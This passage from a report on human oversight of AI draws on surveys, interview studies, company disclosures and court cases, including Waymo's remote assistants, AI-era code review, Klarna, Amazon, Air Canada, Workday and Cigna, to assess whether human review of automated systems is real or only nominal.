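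More worryingly, 56 percent of respondents to the same poll didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. About a third believed they could do it within an hour. A company could test that belief by switching off a tool in a planned drill and timing how long it takes.

In McKinsey's July 2024 survey, 27 percent of respondents whose companies used generative AI said that employees reviewed everything it produced before use, and about as many said that employees checked a fifth or less. The survey predates most companies' use of agents, and the respondents may never have watched anyone do the reviewing.

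Surveys differ on how much AI there is to oversee. Anandarajan reports that 41 percent of organisations use agentic AI in daily operations, and argues that they have been much slower to govern it. In Pearl Meyer's survey, 40 percent of companies were still piloting AI of any kind and 31 percent were experimenting or using it case by case, so at most 29 percent had gone further. Data professionals probably work at companies that use more AI than average, and some may count an ordinary automated workflow as an agent. Until surveys use the same definition of an agent, the reported share of companies with unsupervised agents will depend largely on who is surveyed.

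Respondents' admissions are stronger evidence than their assurances, even when the organisation publishing the admissions hopes to sell a remedy. A manager has a reason to say that her company reviews every output. An auditor who admits he doesn't know who is responsible is the best judge of his own knowledge and gains nothing from the admission.

### How a duty gets lost between teams

Interviews reach far fewer people than surveys, but they can show how a company ends up with a task that nobody does. For *Improvising Accountability*, Gagua (2025) spent about a year and a half inside a Dutch regulator that was developing AI to help choose which businesses to inspect. The study draws on 15 interviews, five meetings, internal documents and notes from everyday conversation. One manager told her, "We thought legal was handling the risk documentation, but they assumed we had it."

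Nobody there had refused the work. Each team had a reasonable belief about the other, and no document settled the matter. Gagua calls the result "responsibility without mandate", meaning that people make decisions they have no formal authority to make. Staff had to work out for themselves what to disclose and who should explain the system. One team built an explanation tool that showed how much each piece of data contributed to a result, then found that most users didn't understand it.

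Gagua argues that this improvising shows resilience and is how people use AI responsibly when formal rules are missing. That is persuasive as a view of the staff, who could have ignored the problem, but less reassuring for a business that the AI selects for inspection. A data scientist who has improvised a safeguard can't insist on it when a manager with a deadline objects, and the safeguard may disappear when she changes jobs. The findings are also preliminary and come from a single public body.

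Companies have similar gaps, but their departments may pass the work on deliberately. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and Britain, most at technology companies and all at organisations with AI in their core business. Ten described departments that worked in isolation, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. In some companies, departments saw compliance paperwork as a distraction from their real goals and wanted another department to take it on. Three participants mentioned new AI councils or steering committees, which some companies had set up to bring departments together.

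Responsibility also moves up to company leaders. One senior data analyst told McCormack and colleagues that in sectors such as finance and insurance, analysts present leaders with several versions of a model, and the leaders choose mainly by their financial targets. The analyst knows that a version is biased, but the choice belongs to a leader who sees the bias as one figure among several. Other participants had noticed bias but said nothing because they expected resistance or leaders had dismissed them before.

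Three of the 15 participants regarded the AI's supplier as accountable for the system, while others thought that so many firms contribute to a modern AI system that nobody could divide accountability among them. Ten said they had to take outside firms' compliance on trust. Yet the standard contracts show that many of those suppliers make the customer responsible for checking.

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023). Many did not think it was their job to answer the questions in ethical guidelines. Someone who writes a general-purpose component can't know whether a customer will use it to sort photographs or job applicants, so component engineers tend to leave the question of harm to whoever builds the product. The product builder, who receives the component ready-made, may assume its author already dealt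 with the question.

Both have a point, so the gap is hard to close. In the hiring example, the engineer who wrote the transcription software knows it struggles with some accents, and the employer knows it is using the software to reject people. The harm is obvious only to someone who knows both facts. Requiring the engineer's company to publish error rates by accent, and the employer to read them before buying, would do more good than telling each of them to feel more responsible.

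These patterns predate chatbots. In *Attributions of Ethical Responsibility by Artificial Intelligence Practitioners* (2020), Will Orr and Jenny Davis interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, who accepted some responsibility for their systems but assigned much of it to the organisations and lawmakers above them and to users. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2020), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues found that companies often acted only after outside pressure such as press coverage, and that staff who raised ethical concerns got little credit in their performance reviews. Companies have since added committees and job titles, but McCormack's participants describe much the same incentives.

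All these interviewers relied on people who were willing to talk, and McCormack and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks. A finding that holds for ten out of 15 in such a group may not hold for two-thirds of the industry. The interviews show that these gaps occur and how they arise, but not how often they occur.

### Records as a substitute for a named owner

If nobody can say beforehand who is responsible, a company can at least keep records that let someone work it out later. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 87 percent said their organisations automatically recorded information about those systems.

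Respondents most often kept records for internal purposes. 74 percent used them to monitor or improve the system's performance, and 65 percent to check that it worked correctly or to find faults. About half kept records to verify that people used the system appropriately. Only 11 percent said that anyone outside, such as a client or regulator, had ever questioned or challenged their records, so a firm can keep bad records for years without finding out.

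Chappidi and colleagues focus mainly on how record-keeping changes the work it describes, an effect they call accountability capture. To log an activity, a company first has to break it into steps that a computer can store, then get staff to work in those steps. Staff soon learn what the log contains and adjust. Some of the changes are good, and one respondent said that colleagues became more serious about documenting what mattered.

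But 23 of the 100 reported that employees had resisted or tried to evade the records. One described people changing large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. A recruiter whose log records minutes per file could do something similar by leaving each file open while she answers email. Her review would then look careful in the log, and her manager might use it to defend a decision she never really considered.

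Even a random sample of 100 would leave that figure uncertain by about eight points either way, and this sample was not random. The respondents came from an online research platform, reported on their own experience, and mostly had five years of it or less. Still, the result is evidence against judging oversight from logs alone. A test with deliberately planted errors is harder to game, because keeping a file open doesn't help a recruiter find the mistake in it.

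### A responsibility matrix for an agent that pays refunds

Large companies often try to prevent these gaps with a RACI matrix, a table that lists tasks and who plays which role in each. The person or team *responsible* does the task, and the one *accountable* approves the work and answers for it. Others are *consulted* before the decision or *informed* afterwards. In *AI Governance in Large-Scale Organizations*, Engel and Duske (2025) built such a matrix for AI from earlier research and interviews with nine governance leaders at multinational companies. They recommend that senior executives hold the accountability centrally while specialists throughout the company do the work.

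Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that reads refund requests, looks up the orders and pays customers. It can pay up to $100 on its own, and clerks review anything larger. A first attempt at a matrix might look like this.

| Task | Does it | Approves it and answers for it | Advises | Is informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which refunds the agent may pay alone | Head of customer service | Chief operating officer | Finance, legal | Refund clerks |
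| Change the agent's instructions | IT team | Head of customer service | Refund clerks | Finance |
| Review refunds above $100 | Refund clerks | Head of customer service | Finance | IT team |
| Check a sample of smaller refunds each month | Finance team | Finance director | Refund clerks | Head of customer service |
| Stop the agent | IT engineer on duty | Head of customer service | The agent's supplier | Chief operating officer |

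Every cell has a name in it, which was not true for Gagua's regulator. Then, at midnight on a Friday, the supplier updates the model. The agent stops checking delivery records and refunds anyone who claims that a parcel never arrived. It makes 200 unjustified refunds a day, averaging $60 each.

The engineer on duty notices the unjustified refunds at nine on Saturday morning, when the shop has lost $4,500 on 75 of them. She can't stop the agent without approval from the head of customer service, who doesn't see her message until nine on Monday. By then the shop has paid 475 unjustified refunds and lost $28,500. Everyone followed the table. If the engineer could have stopped the agent at once, and needed the head of customer service's approval only to restart it, the shop would have saved $24,000.

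The table also has no row for testing the supplier's updates, because the people who wrote it listed only the tasks they already knew about. If asked, IT might have said that the supplier tests its own models, and customer service might have said that testing is IT's job. The bank with the weekly lending model also needed a row for testing updates.

The table also has no row for refunds that the agent wrongly refuses. Finance checks a sample of the refunds it pays, but nobody checks the refusals. If the agent wrongly turned down 200 customers a week, the shop would save money, and the only sign would be complaints. Departments that bear the company's losses will tend to write a table that leaves out customers' losses. Someone who handles complaints should therefore help write it and sample the refusals.

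A matrix also has no column for time. If two clerks each have to review 150 large refunds in a seven-hour day, they have 2.8 minutes for each one. That may be enough to read the customer's message and look at a photograph of the broken item, but not to find out how the agent reached its recommendation.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, cites an experiment in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, while answering a question about American presidents' birthplaces. Reading those messages at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour.

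Checking only the final answer is quicker but can miss a faulty method. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where researchers tested agents on routine work. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the results for each fly, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer looked right. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had worked.

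An agent that ignored delivery records would also give the right answer for every honest customer, so a clerk who checked 20 of its refunds might find nothing wrong. For her to catch the fault, the developer would have to make the screen show whether the agent had looked up the delivery, and her employer would have to give her enough time to check.

Passi and Singh say developers should design agents so that people can trace a result back to the steps that produced it. Deployers, they say, should decide who can halt an agent, withdraw its access to other systems or demand a second run, and should give those people the time and training to do it. The advice is sensible, though the fieldwork behind it took place in a laboratory whose researchers were looking for errors. Overseeing an agent is probably harder for refund clerks, who have a queue to clear.

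Engel and Duske's nine interviewees all led AI governance at their companies. People in that position know who is supposed to do what, but they may be the last to hear when it isn't being done. Before adopting a matrix, a company could show it to the clerks and the night engineer and ask each what they would do at nine on Saturday.

### Do companies give the same reasons in public and in private?

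None of these surveys asked companies directly why they have people oversee AI, so the reasons have to be inferred from other answers. In public, companies often cite the law. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 13 percent of companies say they follow a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53 percent cite the EU AI Act, although nearly half of the companies citing it are outside the EU. Most of the Act's human oversight duties don't apply until December 2027 or later. Some of these companies are probably preparing early, and some may cite the Act because investors have heard of it.

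In interviews, staff talk more about mistakes. Eight of the 15 people who spoke to McCormack and colleagues worried that there were too few people in the loop. They said people notice context that AI misses, and one wanted staff available because customers don't always realise they are dealing with a machine. One compared the ideal arrangement to flying a plane, where the pilot must take over at set points. Two warned that reviewers bring their own biases.

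The same interviewees were less flattering about their employers. They said that companies tend to do the minimum the law requires, that some treat fines as an acceptable risk, and that bonuses often depend on obtaining a compliance certificate. Employees could earn the bonus by assessing their own system generously, which gave them a personal reason to support oversight on paper, whatever purpose the company's website gave for it. Some outside auditors also discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report.

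The reasons given in public and in private partly overlap. Staff seem to want reviewers who catch errors, and companies respond to the law, but people mention the bonus for a certificate only in private. Managers are unlikely to tell a researcher that they keep a reviewer to have someone to blame, so interviews can't rule that motive out. None of these studies compares one company's public statements with what its own staff say in confidence. A researcher could do this by choosing a company that has publicly promised human review and asking its reviewers how many files they clear in a morning.

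## Operating records: how many people check AI, and how fast

Companies sometimes release figures from AI systems in daily use, often because a senator, a union or investors want to see them. Unlike survey answers, these figures don't depend on anyone guessing how much checking goes on.

### Remote staff for driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi can ask a person in an office for help, for example when roadworks block its lane. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these remote staff. Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all replied by letter, but only Waymo said how many it has on duty.

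Waymo (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provide more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though each agent serves fewer because some vehicles are parked or charging.

The ratio matters commercially because a driverless taxi saves little if the company replaces each driver with an office worker. If an agent costs $25 an hour, keeping 70 on duty around the clock would cost $294,000 a week, or about 74 cents per ride. Keeping one on duty for each vehicle around the clock would cost $31.50 per ride, more than many city taxi rides. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that requests for help per mile had fallen as its software improved, and that it expected staffing to change accordingly.

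Seventy people on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of attention a week, or 106 seconds per ride. Waymo says an exchange typically lasts only seconds. If each took 20 seconds, the agents could be overstretched, answering five requests on every ride. They could also be answering one request every ten rides and struggling to stay alert while they wait for the other 98 percent of their shifts. The number on duty isn't enough to tell how busy the agents are.

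The companies also differ in what their remote staff may decide.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the vehicle's questions and suggest a path. A senior team also handles collisions and talks to the police | The vehicle, which can reject advice. The senior team could edge a stopped vehicle off a fast road at 2 mph, but has done so only in training |
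| Tesla | Give advice, change the route, nudge the vehicle a short distance | The remote operator in rare cases, who may drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or propose another | The vehicle |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve moves outside the vehicle's pre-approved behavior | The vehicle |
| Zoox, Nuro, and Aurora (trucks) | Give information or guidance | The vehicle |

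In most of these arrangements, the software checks the person's advice, which reverses the usual order. This safeguard does not always work. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo vehicle that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A single case can't show how often remote agents introduce such errors.

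Markey's staff also object to where Waymo's agents work. The company's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and Waymo later wrote in a letter that about half are. The agents there hold Philippine driving licences, and a signal takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between them and a vehicle, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. The extra tenth of a second would matter a great deal if they were steering, but much less when they take several seconds to answer a question. The objection about licences is stronger because an agent's answer can depend on local traffic law, though Waymo says it trains these agents on local road rules.

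In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) rejects the industry's distinction between advising and driving. He argues that the test should be whether the vehicle and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo's best evidence on that test is its own crash record. Over its first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. But we can't tell from this record how much the remote staff contribute, or whether the vehicles would be less safe with 35 people on duty.

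All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that the number of requests would be misleading, because the vehicle resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a good reason to publish both the number of requests and the number of answers that changed what the vehicle did.

Motional's letter reports that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that about 6 percent do now. Motional presents the change as progress, and it probably is, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. The total would have fallen by almost nine-tenths if the number of other interactions stayed the same, but if the total didn't change, other interactions rose from 10 in every hundred to 94.

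### What happened to review when programmers doubled their output

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of code review. A programmer proposes a change to the code in a *pull request*, a colleague comments on it or approves it, and the system stores the time of each step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses these records at an unnamed mid-sized software company. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

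In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a "2×" target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. By April 2026 the average active developer produced 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. In their main estimate, he and his colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to AI, though the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it. Review changed as follows.

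| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a month per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an automated tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. For every 100 pull requests before the surge, there were 310 after it, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

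By the same rough arithmetic, the number of pull requests with a written comment rose from 39 to 65, so people did not check less in total. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She may have read those changes and found nothing that needed a comment, but a careful approval without comment looks the same in the log as a careless one.

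Careful review did not get faster either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written human comment took about 63 hours or more from start to finish, compared with about 73 hours or more in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful review, and late in the period it began approving some automatically. Zoox, by contrast, says it can call in more remote staff or put fewer taxis on the road if its remote staff are too busy.

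The company's figures showed no damage from this. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss outages, undiscovered bugs and code that becomes harder to maintain.

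Human reviewers may never have caught many serious errors, in which case the break-even rule supports cutting their work. Or automated reviewers may now catch the errors people used to catch. The company could test this by planting 50 known bugs and recording whether a person, a tool or neither caught each one.

Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same programmer in the same month, the AI-written changes were as likely as the others to get a human review and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to completion. The system was short of reviewers, which affected all the code that passed through it.

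This company paid for unlimited AI tools and pushed its staff to use them, so it is not typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI code from 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The median rate for AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it mainly reflects who uses AI heavily.

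The human review rate fell below 30 percent for a group the analysis calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once. But only about half of that group's work got a human review in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI probably worsened an existing habit of skipping review.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and some people were steering the AI agent instead of independently checking its code. A log that counts such steering as review would overstate oversight. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds to review AI-written code. He et al. found no such increase at their company, so the extra work per change may depend on the project.

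### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which locked customers out of the checkout for about six hours. According to the Financial Times, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026) repeats this account in *Proceed with caution*, along with Amazon's denial that any such requirement exists.

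In a statement, Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and the mistake spread further than Amazon's systems should have allowed.

Internal documents reported in the press do not fit that statement well. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. An early version of a document for the meeting named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that reference was removed beforehand. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporarily stricter rules for changing code.

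Both sides could be partly right if Treadwell proposed a rule that Amazon later narrowed or dropped. The settings that determine who can approve a change would resolve the disagreement, but only Amazon can see them. It is therefore safer to treat the sign-off rule as a reported plan than as an established practice.

If Amazon's explanation of the incident is correct, a senior engineer's approval might not have prevented it, because the engineer would have had to know that the wiki was out of date. A limit on how much of the site one change can affect would have reduced the damage even if no one noticed the mistake. Amazon says it has since addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

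Senior sign-off also takes a lot of time. Suppose a senior engineer has eight junior colleagues who each produce 44 changes a month, the rate at He and colleagues' company. If they all use AI, she has to approve about 17 changes every working day. This takes more than four hours if she spends 15 minutes on each change, and if she spends only one minute, her approval is close to a formality. Amazon had also announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026, which may have made experienced reviewers harder to find.

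Amazon tends to attribute such failures to its engineers' actions. GeekWire reports that in February, Amazon's cloud division blamed a disruption the previous December on a user error in setting access controls, not on its AI coding tool. That may be accurate, but an engineer usually takes the final step when such a tool is involved, so a company can nearly always find a human error to report.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank bring people back

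Customer service staff oversee a chatbot mainly by taking over when it can't help. If a company cuts too many of them, customers have no quick way to get a wrong answer corrected.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which it said equaled the work of 700 full-time agents. It said customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25 percent. Outside contractors had done much of this work, and Klarna had also stopped most hiring, so the 700 is an estimate of labor saved, not a count of dismissals.

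In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people to work remotely on flexible shifts, so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna kept its AI assistant, and by November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents.

None of the 2024 figures indicated that this would happen. A chat may last two minutes because the assistant solved the problem or because the customer gave up. The fall in repeat enquiries was better evidence that problems were being solved, but customers who give up don't write again either. Klarna could have had people check a random sample of finished chats and published the share in which the customer got the right answer.

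In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank apologised and reversed the decision. It admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

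Even the bank's own figure only weakly supported the cuts. If each call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls are about 333 hours of work, enough for nine full-time employees. To free 45 people, the average call would have to last more than 50 minutes, or the bot would have to take over far more calls later.

Klarna said it brought people back because it had given cost too much weight, while Commonwealth Bank said it had misjudged how much work remained. Both companies gave these explanations after outside pressure or attention, and neither published its bot's error rate. The bank's case is more informative because the union could see the overtime and raise it before a tribunal.

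### Security analysts who kept the decision

A company can also have the AI answer questions and leave every decision to its staff. The Canadian security firm eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied this arrangement among 45 analysts who investigate possible cyberattacks. Over ten months, they put 3,090 queries to GPT-4. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports that the analysts used it mainly to make sense of technical data and improve their writing, and kept authority over decisions.

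About 31 percent of the queries concerned understanding, analysing or writing computer commands, and 22 percent concerned writing or editing text, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). Some analysts became regular users, but 41 percent of the conversations were one-offs.

An analyst can oversee an AI much more easily than the recruiter can. When she asks what a suspicious command does, she already has the alert in front of her, and a wrong answer has no effect unless she acts on it. She also has a reason to read the reply because she wants to know the answer, whereas a recruiter receives 300 scores whether or not she has any questions.

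The drawback is that the AI does less. The analysts averaged about seven queries each a month, which can't have replaced much labor. The record is also only a count of their questions, so it can't show how often a wrong explanation misled someone. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites another trial, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, which suggests that the risk is real. Summaries that an AI wrote alone often left out critical details or added inaccuracies, while analysts working with the AI could produce clearer summaries with less effort.

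### Which measures separate real oversight from nominal oversight

Four measures would help an outsider judge whether a reviewer is really checking. Companies publish fragments of them.

| Measure | What it can show | What these companies have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Whether the reviewer could have read the material | Waymo gives "seconds" as the typical length of an exchange. Klarna gave the length of its chats |
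| Override rate | Whether the reviewer ever changes the result | All seven driverless-vehicle companies withheld how often staff intervene |
| Errors caught | Whether the reviewer changes the right results | None has published a catch rate. He and colleagues report only indirect signs, such as reversed changes |
| Power to stop | Whether a doubt has any effect | The vehicle companies describe what staff may do. Amazon denies the one new power that the press reported |

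Time per case is most useful for showing that people aren't really checking. ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too short for even a skilled doctor to review one. A longer time proves much less, because reviewers can take longer without checking more carefully.

Override rates are easy to misread because they count correct and mistaken overrides alike. Suppose a tool makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases, and two reviewers each override it 30 times. The first corrects 30 errors, while the second overrides 30 correct results and misses every error. Both have an override rate of 3 percent, but the second has made the results worse. To tell them apart, the company has to count the errors each one catches, which it can do by planting errors or by having an expert recheck a random sample.

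The power to stop a system also does little good if nobody uses it in time. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash could have braked but was not watching the road. A company could report how often staff had stopped a system, how long they took to do so, and whether it penalised anyone for a false alarm.

Several companies already collect better data than they release. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, Tesla audits selected sessions every week, and Motional tracks how long its staff take to connect and resolve a request. Companies may withhold this data even when their results are good. A rival could learn a lot from how often a competitor's vehicles meet situations they can't handle, and the first company to publish its staff's error rate would get the bad press even if other companies' staff missed more errors.

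Companies disclose selectively, so the available figures are a biased sample. They volunteer figures that flatter them, such as rides per week or the length of a chat, while less flattering ones tend to come from unions, leaked documents and researchers with special access. He and colleagues could report falling review rates partly because they agreed to keep the company anonymous. Such cases don't show that oversight is failing everywhere, and the companies' letters don't show that it is working.

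An independent auditor could test the staff without revealing trade secrets. In 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance, including a multi-day visit to one of its centres. Waymo reports that the audit confirmed its policies and practices follow the industry's guidelines. An auditor with that much access could also show the agents 200 recorded road scenes, some with misleading suggestions from the vehicle, and publish the share they got right.

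## Court rulings and accidents: who paid and who was blamed

A company can decline to tell a senator how often its staff step in, but it can't refuse a judge as easily. Lawsuits and accident investigations force companies to explain who was checking a system and to back up the explanation with records. Most of the lawsuits here are unfinished, though, and a judge's decision to let a claim proceed doesn't mean it has been proven.

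### Air Canada and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot stated that customers who had already travelled could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The answer linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

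Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* at British Columbia's small-claims tribunal. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, a description that people often attribute to the airline itself. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was simply part of a website for which Air Canada was responsible.

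Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, which would have made the customer responsible for checking the chatbot's answer. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Businesses that buy chatbots usually agree by contract to check the output, and by this reasoning they can't pass that job to the public just by publishing the right answer elsewhere. A clear contract term might have helped Air Canada, but it didn't file a copy of the fare conditions it relied on.

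Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages, and the airline said it would comply. The ruling has little weight as a precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the ruling leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. But the duty Rivers applied, to take reasonable care to give customers accurate information, doesn't depend on the technology.

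The sum also gives an airline little reason to pay for checking such answers. If the same answer had cost 1,000 customers the same amount each and 20 of them had brought claims, Air Canada would have paid about $16,000, while the customers would have lost about $650,000.

### Workday: can a developer be the employer's agent?

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and never got one. He is Black and over 40 and has a disability, and in 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) records that the judge dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it, and that the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, filed a brief supporting him.

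American discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, and a software supplier does not clearly fit any of these groups. Workday says its customers control the hiring process and make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found no support for treating Workday as an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She distinguished Workday's software from software that mechanically applies criteria the employer has set.

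On this theory, the recruiter's work affects the developer's liability as well as her employer's. Workday has a better defence if recruiters read the applications and made up their own minds, because their employers then delegated less. If recruiters passed on whatever the software recommended, Workday looks more like the company that rejected the applicants. The employer stays liable in either case, so an applicant who can prove that oversight was nominal gains a second company to sue. The European court reasoned similarly in the SCHUFA case when it asked how strongly the bank had relied on the score.

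Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join Mobley's age claim. Workday objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Judge Lin found that Mobley had adequately alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people. A collective claim suits this kind of harm because a bias too small for any one employer to notice could show up clearly across all of Workday's customers.

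Workday told the court that its system had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. That number counts applications, not people, and doesn't show how many an AI feature had scored. The case was still pending when Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026) described it in April 2026. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated or whether Workday really was an agent.

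### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2 seconds

The American insurer Cigna promised in its policies that a medical director, a doctor on its staff, would decide whether care was medically necessary. ProPublica reported in 2023 that for many cheaper tests, a system called PXDX compared each test with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted it, and sent mismatches to a doctor to deny. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 denials. PXDX seems closer to a lookup table than to modern AI, but either would raise the same legal issue.

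The more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022 took an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 47 doctors over those two months.

Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay for a small test than to review the claim. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Reviews costing more than $135 each would have eliminated the saving. Cigna also expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

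Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Cigna argued that it had followed its policies because doctors used the algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna could not reasonably read its policies as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also requires a licensed professional to make such denials, and he reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request can't even oversee the algorithm.

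Judges rarely describe nominal oversight this directly, but at this stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial. Comparing two codes takes far less time than reading a patient's file, so the dispute is partly about which of these the policy promised. A patient who reads that a doctor will decide whether her care is necessary would surely expect the doctor to look at more than the codes.

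The judge dismissed three of the six patients' claims about the algorithm because Cigna produced evidence that PXDX had not handled their denials, and they had nothing to contradict it. Insured people can't see which system processed their claims unless the insurer tells them. The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the terms that covered their treatment. The patients can still seek an order requiring Cigna to change how it reviews claims.

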